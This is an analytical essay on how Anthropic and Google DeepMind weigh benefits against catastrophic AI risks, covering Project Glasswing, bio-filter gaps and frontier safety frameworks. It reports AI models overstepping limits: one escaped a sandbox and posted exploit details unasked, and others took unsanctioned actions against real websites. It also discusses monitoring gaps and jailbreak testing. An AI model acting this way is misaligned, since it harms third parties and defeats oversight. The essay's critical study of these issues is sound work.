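- It passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower threshold on all six.
- In a trial in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, the protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous level of ability.
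- Specialists who probed the model for two days found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas.

The last two results are more relevant because they come closer to real weapons work than a set of questions does. Anthropic rated the risk "low", with "substantial uncertainty". This was the highest of its four ratings, and this was the only category for which Anthropic listed capability monitoring as the sole current protection.

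Anthropic already vetted some users by hand and exempted them from the classifiers, so it could have compromised by widening the filters and exempting more biologists. Delays would still have slowed research, and small laboratories might have been left out, but this would probably have done much less harm than blocking everyone. Anthropic promised to consider different approaches but gave no estimate for any of them.

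The final verdict again lists life-science research as a benefit. This is not double counting as long as the risk left by the narrower filters is counted too, and the "low" risk rating includes it.

Anthropic later changed the threshold for this category. In February the category covered models able to "significantly help" such a team, but since May a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. This loosened the policy, although the lower damage requirement tightened it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. That degree of help might have been enough under the February wording.

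### Higher ratings and the same verdict in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers events up to 15 July. By then the company had Claude Mythos 5, which it offered by invitation, and Claude Fable 5, a public version with the same weights and broader filters. It also had an unreleased "Model 2". The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), went through the new ratings, which compare with February's as follows:

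| Risk | February rating | August rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, according to rud.is |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, with February's rating corrected to low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

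(The blog describes the rating for automated research as unchanged, which does not fit February's "very low".)

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating mainly because of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. It thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

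Mowshowitz, who went through the whole document in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic again found its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. He lists eleven benefits. The first is the handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release and gave to defenders through Project Glasswing. Others include refusing certain surveillance and weapons uses, supporting safety laws, building robust safeguards, publishing information about risks, and working on the character and welfare of its models. Beneficial deployments, which came first in the February section, are now last.

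Most of these items describe responsible conduct, which is awkward to count as a benefit because Anthropic's safeguards had already lowered its risk ratings. Weighing the same safeguards as benefits against those ratings would count them twice. They are a separate benefit only to the extent that other developers copy them or governments come to require them. Anthropic made that argument in February, but a list of good practices does not show how often either happens.

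Similarly, Glasswing's careful release is better than a careless one, but it avoids harm that Anthropic's own model would have caused. The separate benefit is that defenders repair flaws. Anthropic counted this benefit without weighing it against a rated risk of cyberattack, because the August report, like the policy, leaves that threat out. As rud.is points out, cyber capabilities still influenced the misalignment rating, the monitoring and several other parts of the report. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

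Anthropic had made some progress on acceleration since February. It now shortens or paraphrases parts of what its models write while they work, so that rivals learn less from copying them. To test this, it trained base models on transcripts of real use and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in agentic coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed. They applied only to Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The test measures part of the concern about acceleration, though investment and rivalry may well matter more than copying.

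Anthropic uses Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other internal work and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its benefits therefore have to come through Anthropic's research and position in the industry. Its risks are sabotage, theft and faster AI research. Anthropic would have to weigh the benefits against the risks if it made a determination for Model 2 alone, but not for a general finding about the company.

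The next determination is due around February 2027 if Anthropic keeps to its six-month limit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 came out after the August report's coverage date, so the next determination will be the first to cover it.

### Eleven months without biological filters

In August, Anthropic disclosed that an important part of its February risk assessment had been wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for blocking biological weapons content did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

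A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of conversations that the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers never received them. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often too loosely to stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The Next Web cites a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

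Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | What Anthropic's staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

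They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that had potentially harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes that serious help with a weapon takes sustained work. Mowshowitz is less sure that it does, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

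The outcome is fairly reassuring about the contractors but much less so about the assessment. In February, Anthropic listed the classifiers and its manual vetting of exempt users among its protections, but about 50,000 people it had not vetted were in effect exempt at the time. It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected February's rating to "low" and writes that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely.

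Mowshowitz recalls another failure that went unnoticed, an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. The company found out only when a breach at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The August argument on misalignment is vulnerable to such failures because, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, many of its steps take the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there was none. That inference depends on good monitoring, but according to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors sampled just 0.2% of the traffic on which the cyber incidents occurred.

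The February verdict rested on a rating that was one step too low, for a reason Anthropic could have found by checking its own settings. This does not mean that the true risk is high. When the rating was corrected, the verdict stayed the same, with no visible recalculation. Perhaps the benefits were so large that one step made no difference, or perhaps the ratings have little effect on the verdict. The reasoning is only two sentences long, so an outsider cannot tell which.

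### What could have changed the verdict

Numbers would help to settle that, and the August report gives some for novel biological weapons. As Mowshowitz recounts them, Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is ten times higher, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

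Anthropic also estimated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a biological attack could do at least ten times as much harm as the pandemic. The top of its range works out to a 0.2% chance a year. A 0.2% chance of a disaster ten times as damaging as COVID-19 is equivalent to a 2% chance of a COVID-sized one, so the expected damage is about twice that of the 1% example.

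A determination needs to count only the share of this risk that Anthropic's models add. If that share were one hundredth, a number chosen only for illustration, the benefits would have to be worth at least several billion dollars a year to justify this risk, before counting any others. Mowshowitz considers the underlying estimates too low, especially the chance of accidental release. If the estimates were higher, the benefits would have to be larger still.

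The benefits have no comparable estimate. The February report's figure of 10,000 scientists cannot be compared with a sum in dollars or lives. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a separate annual publication, comes closer to such an estimate. It credits defenders using Claude with finding over 33,000 serious security flaws, though finding a flaw does not mean it has been fixed. It also credits the World Health Organization's Africa office with cutting the time for its report on an Ebola outbreak from as much as a day to under an hour.

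February's determination contains no limit either. Anthropic wrote that it would not preserve its frontier position "at all costs", but it did not say what would lead it to give that position up. Its recommendations for the whole industry could have served as a limit, but it did not make the determination depend on them. It did believe at the time that its models met the recommendation for non-novel weapons.

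Anthropic also did not name a result that would have reversed its finding. It expected higher risks to require a fuller account of the benefits, but did not discuss whether the benefits might be insufficient. Mowshowitz mentions no limit or condition for reversal in describing the August determination. A modest condition would have been enough. For example, Anthropic could have said it would withdraw the finding if it rated any risk as moderate, or if a second undetected gap in the biological filters came to light.

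### Outside checks and the question of objectivity

METR, an outside reviewer, examined the February report's section on automated research, with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of the risk as very low. The rating may still be correct, but METR's conclusion weakens the support for the benefit determination, which started from low risks in every category. METR did not review the benefits section.

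Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an external review of the August report. Anthropic instead had Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, check the misalignment section against internal documents and messages, which took 24 minutes. The model first noted its conflict of interest. It judged the section largely faithful but in one place "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it criticized the complete redaction of an informative incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published without fully addressing them. Although the review produced real criticism, a model under assessment is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

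Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's verdict: "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits and thinks much depends on how Anthropic behaves in future, but he doubts that the section belongs in a Risk Report. He still welcomed the August report as a whole because it revealed embarrassing failures that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

Those disclosures are a partial answer to him, since they show that Anthropic can report facts against its own interest. But they all concern risks, where Anthropic has incidents to investigate, ratings to correct and outside testers who sometimes prove it wrong. Hardly anything could disprove its claims to have influenced a law or another developer's practices, so a biased judgment about them would be much harder to detect. The February section on benefits lists successes but no programme that fell short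 of Anthropic's hopes.

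## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to defenders

The first benefit Anthropic claimed in August 2026 was its handling of Claude Mythos Preview. It had announced the model on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose who got the model based on defensive benefits, but its safety framework did not require the restriction.

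### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance, and could often turn them into working exploits. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Maintainers have since fixed all of these flaws.

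The benchmark results are less informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in one hacking test on every attempt, which mainly shows that the test had become too easy. In a harder test, Anthropic gave the model crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn one into an attack that could copy a secret. Mythos Preview did this using four different flaws, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage from an attack, so a success was not a complete attack on Firefox.

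Outside testers also found limits. An early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But the simulated network had weak defences, and the model failed in a separate simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The model may be more capable than these tests showed, because its results kept improving up to the token limit the testers set.

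### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, including penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source organisations.

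The choice of partners makes sense because a fix in Linux or a major browser protects everyone who installs the update. A few dozen organisations can therefore protect many people, and they are easier to vet and monitor than the general public.

Anthropic relied heavily on that vetting. It used classifiers to monitor for misuse, including writing computer worms, which is rarely legitimate, and developing exploits, which defenders sometimes need to do. But it did not block anything the classifiers flagged, so that trusted defenders could work freely. For models on general release, it planned to block worm writing and most exploit development.

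On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not describe. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Published criteria would have made it easier to see why only some succeeded.

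### A decision outside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the four thresholds in version 3.1 of that policy, in force since 2 April, concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July without adding a cyberattack threshold.

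The policy required Anthropic to explain how such a capable new model changed the analysis in its February Risk Report. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale if it had considered only the threats the policy covers.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the danger. At launch it warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In June it wrote that a successful attack on a new partner's code "could be catastrophic". The policy is meant for catastrophic risks, although a footnote limits the term to the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Even so, Anthropic (2026) included offensive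 cyber operations among the four kinds of risk in its June proposals for regulating frontier developers, and its separate framework for legal compliance also covers them.

The policy did not cover cyberattacks, so its rules did not apply to Anthropic's most developed defensive argument. Anthropic did not have to say how much cyber risk would justify withholding a model, or weigh the attacks a model might enable against the flaws it might help fix. Although the argument depended heavily on what rivals would soon build, Anthropic did not need the board and trust approval that the policy requires when marginal risk plays a major role. Anthropic could also lift the restriction without breaking or changing the policy.

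In Anthropic's favour, the restriction was stricter than its own policy required. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it could still take precautions beyond those required. A framework should allow that, but a company that restricts a model voluntarily can also lift the restriction when it chooses, and outsiders then have no rule for judging whether it did so too soon.

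In the system card, Anthropic explicitly weighs defensive benefits only once, against risks from the model's own behaviour rather than from criminal misuse. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a sandbox and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic judged, in one sentence and without figures, that the model's potential, "especially in defensive cybersecurity", justified the "seemingly-manageable" risks of its behaviour. The benefit does not directly offset these risks, because using the model to fix a browser does not make it less likely to act recklessly.

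### The case for a head start

Anthropic's argument for Glasswing is that defenders can use the model to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. In June it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Attackers could then find and exploit flaws much more cheaply. If defenders fix a flaw before then and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw.

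A restricted release is clearly safer than giving everyone the unfiltered model at once, but it is harder to show that it is safer than withholding the model completely. Withholding it leaves the flaws it could find in place until another developer's model finds them, though it also avoids the risk that attackers gain access through a partner.

Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders' fixes would prevent 600 serious attacks if access stayed contained, and that a leak would cancel this benefit and lead to 3,000 extra attacks. The restricted release then does more good than harm if the chance of a leak is below one in six. If defenders fix only half as many flaws and prevent 300 attacks, the chance of a leak has to be below one in eleven. Because slow patching reduces the benefit, it also makes the same security risk harder to justify.

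### How fast defenders fix flaws

By 22 May, when Anthropic published its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Defenders were now limited by how quickly people could check the flaws, report them and write patches, work that took much longer than finding them.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

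| Flaws rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical after checking | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking, at the maintainers' request.)

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected that share to rise, since many reports were recent and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that the model was adding work to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average leaves out unpatched flaws, it may well make patching look faster than it is.

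If the rest of the model's estimates prove as accurate as those already checked, the scan has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At 75 patches every six weeks, roughly the rate since launch, maintainers would need about six years to fix them all. At ten times that rate, they would need about seven months, which is within Anthropic's forecast of when rivals would catch up. The head start for open-source software therefore depended on much faster patching.

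Companies can fix their own code faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests defenders could have got part of the benefit without Mythos Preview, although Anthropic says public models miss the most sophisticated flaws.

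Anthropic's support also only partly matched what open-source projects needed. Most of it came as credits for using the model, but the projects were short of people to handle the reports. Credits help if the model also writes patches, as many partners now have it do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Patching live flaws is one of the fund's three priorities.

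A patch protects only those who install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw. Once attackers have such a model, a hospital that takes a month to install an update could be exposed for almost all of that month. This makes it more important to distribute patches before attackers have comparable models, and counting patches overstates how many people are safe.

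### When rivals catch up and whether access stays contained

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, five months after Glasswing began and three months after Anthropic made its forecast. The release shows that a developer planning to give defenders a head start should not count on a full year, although one release doesn't disprove a forecast about many companies, and Astra came with safeguards. Defenders lose their head start once attackers can freely use a comparable model, either because its developer released it with weak safeguards or because somebody broke strong ones.

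Adding partners lets more defenders fix flaws, but it also raises the chance that someone misuses the access or loses control of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation had a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of a serious leak. Over six months, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with 50 partners and 11% with 200. In the earlier example, an 11% chance would be acceptable if fixes prevented 600 attacks but not if they prevented only 300.

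Anthropic has some control over this risk. Partners use the model through Anthropic or large cloud services, so Anthropic can cut off a compromised account, which it could not do with stolen weights. Its classifiers should also help it notice misuse. However, Anthropic did not report in either of its two Glasswing updates how often the classifiers flagged anything or whether it removed a partner, so outsiders cannot tell how well access stayed contained.

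The limits on access also exclude many defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview.

### Fable, Mythos and the test for wider release

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It intended to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In April it set no date for those releases and no measurable standard for the safeguards.

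On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it declared its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The two statements may be compatible, because Anthropic first wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, then accepted imprecise ones that would also block harmless requests. But without a published standard, nobody outside the company can tell what changed in that week.

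The two new models are really one model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. Access developed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Users | Cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Monitoring without blocking |
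| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | No change announced |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | General public | Weaker model answers |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other new models | Security professionals approved for one of three access tiers | Less blocking, depending on tier |

With this split, Anthropic could offer a powerful model to the public without ending the defenders' head start, provided the safeguards held. The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Nobody found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) in a bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours. Outside red-teamers found none for long tasks either, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. A thousand hours is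 also not much testing, since a thousand attackers could match it in an hour. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Anthropic put speed of release ahead of convenience for some legitimate users. It also sent most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, accepting a burden on research that it had been reluctant to impose in February. Defenders outside Glasswing also lost out, because the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios. The October programme partly fixes this, because security professionals on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* can get reduced blocking even on an ordinary paid plan.

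Anthropic's condition for wider release concerned only the safeguards. It did not require partners to have fixed a certain share of the flaws in their software, or users to have installed the patches. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, because the public can't use the model for attacks. But if the safeguards fail, the unpatched flaws determine how much damage attackers can do. A second condition, such as requiring patches for most of the serious flaws reported to maintainers, would have limited that damage.

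### What would show that the head start worked

The number of flaws found is weak evidence that the head start worked, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. At launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the flaws fixed and the lessons learned. Its May update came well before that deadline and gave useful figures for open-source projects. For partners' own software, it gave a total for flaws found but only examples of fixes.

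A better measure would be how many flaws defenders fixed before attackers could have found them. Researchers could estimate this by giving a later rival model two versions of the same software, one from April and one from just before the rival's release. If the rival found 100 serious flaws in the April version and 70 were gone from the later one, defenders would have fixed 70% of the flaws it could have exploited. Ordinary maintenance would have removed some of those flaws anyway, so researchers would also need to run the same test on similar software outside Glasswing.

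Anyone assessing Glasswing's effect would need to know how many users had installed the fixes, and whether attacks on partners' software fell compared with attacks on similar products. Attack figures alone could mislead, because attacks might rise as criminals get better tools, even if they would have risen more without Glasswing.

At launch, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone with the document can recompute it. When Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, outsiders can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April, and the patch date to see how long defenders took to fix it.

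## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's framework has a cyber threshold, which Anthropic's lacks, and openly states that a benefit can help make a dangerous model acceptable, which OpenAI's does not. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to publish such a model's weights if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also gives harm to innovation as a reason for keeping some safeguards lighter. It sets no level of risk above which either argument no longer applies.

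### Capability levels and the route to release

Google builds the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Each level comes with a recommended security standard for the model's weights.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Security level | Google's reasons |
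|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the people the model helps most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on that scale | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation probably make costlier security unwarranted |
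| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on that scale | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself |
| Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | Theft could have lasting effects, but the weights matter less than the systems around them |
| Research automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies substantial costs to innovation |

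The numbers follow RAND's five-step scale. Google added level 2+, which strengthens level 2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. A model reaches the other if it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Unlike OpenAI, Google gives no figures to define "severe", and it gives none for "significant" either. The distinction matters because a model at a TCL gets a lighter review than one at a level for severe harm.

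Google tests for dangerous abilities with early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response plan. For a model at a CCL, it develops and tests safeguards, then assesses the residual risk, supported by a safety case. A model at a TCL needs the risk assessment but no safety case. In both cases, an "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company. For the research and misalignment levels, this also applies to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

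Google may keep developing a model at a CCL without this approval, as long as the weights are secure enough. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires safeguards during development at its Critical threshold.

### What makes a risk acceptable

A model below all the levels is automatically acceptable. A model at a misuse level is acceptable only if its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and its weights are adequately secure.

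Google does not specify how much risk is acceptable. According to the glossary, the capability levels determine this, but they describe a model before safeguards are applied, not the risk that remains afterwards. Google also considers safeguards adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", which is as circular as OpenAI's "sufficiently addressed".

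The factors Google lists for judging residual misuse risk all concern harm. They include how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is, how many people will have access, what other public models can do, and how often similar incidents have happened. Innovation comes up in a note after the acceptance rule, where Google calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough. Google adds that safeguards and their effects should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

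Because Google weighs risk against innovation, proportionality apparently depends on how much a safeguard would hinder useful work, as well as how grave the danger is. Since the note concerns when a risk is low enough, the effect on useful work can influence whether Google releases a model at all, as well as which filters it uses. Unlike British safety regulators, Google sets no level of risk above which it stops considering that effect.

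Competitors' models can also affect which safeguards a Google model needs, but not how it is classified. Google defines its misuse levels by comparing a model with a world without generative AI, so a capability still counts as dangerous even if every competitor offers it. When Google judges residual risk, however, it may consider that a competitor's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. In that case, Google's own release adds little risk and can need fewer safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce when it reduces safeguards for this reason or to stay more protective than the competitor.

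### How benefits moved closer to the decision

Version 3.1 mentions benefits, innovation, proportionality or defence in these places:

| Passage | Role |
|---|---|
| The framework enables Google's "AI innovation and deployment" | Preamble |
| Google will revise the framework as it learns more about risks and benefits | Preamble |
| Models at a TCL get a proportionate process | Factor in setting safeguards |
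| Recommended security is proportionate to the risk, and Google may adjust it if open release is beneficial enough | Factor in setting safeguards |
| Defences and innovation costs affect the security level for individual capabilities | Factor in setting safeguards |
| Safeguards should balance safety with innovation | Factor in setting safeguards, with an effect on release |
| The benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks | Way of meeting a condition of release |

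In version 1.0, benefits affected only the design of safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) noted that dangerous capabilities "may have closely associated positive capabilities" and that misuse can be hard to distinguish from beneficial use. For these reasons, it said it would tailor its safeguards to each case. It left the balance between risk and "access and innovation" for future work.

That version also came closer than any other edition to setting a numerical limit. One of its options was to set a maximum number of incidents in advance and release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met that target. If Google had adopted this option and published the number, outsiders could have compared it with actual incidents. But the options were illustrative, and Google had not decided which ones each capability required.

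In February 2025 Google replaced these options with a single process based on safety cases. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that every critical capability warrants this thorough treatment. The change extended the review to more models but dropped the idea of setting a target in advance. In the same version, Google began citing harm to innovation as a reason for its security recommendations and introduced the exception for open weights.

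Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) included both considerations in a new summary of what makes a risk acceptable. Version 3.1 tightened this summary slightly by deleting "for example" from the statement that a risk is acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions hold, which leaves less room for unlisted reasons. Version 3.1 also extended the open-weights exception to the stealth TCL.

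Google weakened its commitment to halt deployment or development. In 2024, it wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it "would" put deployment or development on hold or take extra steps, such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may" include a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention putting development on hold, though Google is still not allowed to deploy a model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

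### Publishing the weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy them and try to remove the safeguards. Protecting the weights from theft then serves no purpose. A strict security requirement would therefore rule out open release for any model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so Google needs an exception if it wants to keep that option.

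The exception rests on an explicit comparison of benefits and risks, but Google doesn't specify which benefits count. They might include independent safety research, cheaper access for poorer users, or new tools for defenders. Google also doesn't have to publish the comparison or show that the benefits exceed the risks by any margin. Taken alone, the clause applies the netting rule from the earlier worked example to a kind of release that no company can reverse.

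The condition on residual risk may limit how far benefits can justify publishing a model's weights, and this seems the better reading of the text. Publishing weights is a form of external deployment, and the benefits clause replaces only the security requirement, so the risk with safeguards still has to be acceptable. A model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon should fail that test however useful it is, because users could remove its safeguards. But the limit depends on how Google interprets "acceptable". If a competitor had already published a similar model, Google could conclude that its own would add little risk, and then that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

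The exception even covers models that can automate AI research, for which Google recommends level 4 security because theft could be catastrophic. It is hard to think of a benefit that would justify giving those weights to everyone. Google could have excluded these models from the exception without losing much, and so set at least one limit that no benefit could override.

### Defenders' gains in the cyber level

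Google counts defenders' gains when it decides how well to protect a model with strong cyber abilities from theft. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) argued that cybersecurity might improve as models reached this level, so the net harm from a theft was ambiguous and did not clearly justify expensive security. Version 3.1 makes much the same argument.

This argument concerns the size of the cyber risk itself, but defenders can use a model whether or not weak security lets a thief have it too, so their work only makes a theft less damaging. In a hypothetical case where a stolen model led to 400 extra attacks and defenders with AI stopped 300 of them, the theft would still cause 100. Google would need to compare those 100 attacks, and the chance of a theft, with the cost of better security.

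Timing also matters, because thieves could use the model immediately, while defenders were still repairing their software. Repairs were slow even for the open-source projects that Anthropic alerted early.

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, yet level 2+ is designed mainly to stop insiders and non-state groups. Google therefore accepts some risk of theft by a state, partly to avoid hindering innovation. It gave the same reasons for level 2 in September 2025 and for level 2+ in April 2026, so those reasons can't be used to decide which level is right.

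Defenders' gains could also affect whether a model reaches the cyber level. The first two versions defined the cyber levels by what a model could do, such as automating an attack or cutting its cost by a factor of ten. Since version 3.0, the definition has depended on the additional harm Google expects. For example, high-impact attacks might cost $10 billion a year without generative AI, $25 billion if only attackers had a model, and $14 billion if defenders had it too. The additional harm would be $15 billion if Google ignored defenders' use of the model and $4 billion if it included that use. The framework doesn't specify which figure to use, so a model could stay below the level because Google predicts repairs that defenders haven't yet made.

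Such predictions would be difficult to check. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from CBRN weapons "highly uncertain" because it had little historical data. An estimate of how many attacks defenders will prevent would add another uncertain figure.

### Security that depends on the rest of the industry

Google believes that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. Its 2025 announcement applied this argument to the security of model weights, which it called a collective-action problem. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief can target the least protected one. Anthropic used the same kind of argument to justify rewriting its policy.

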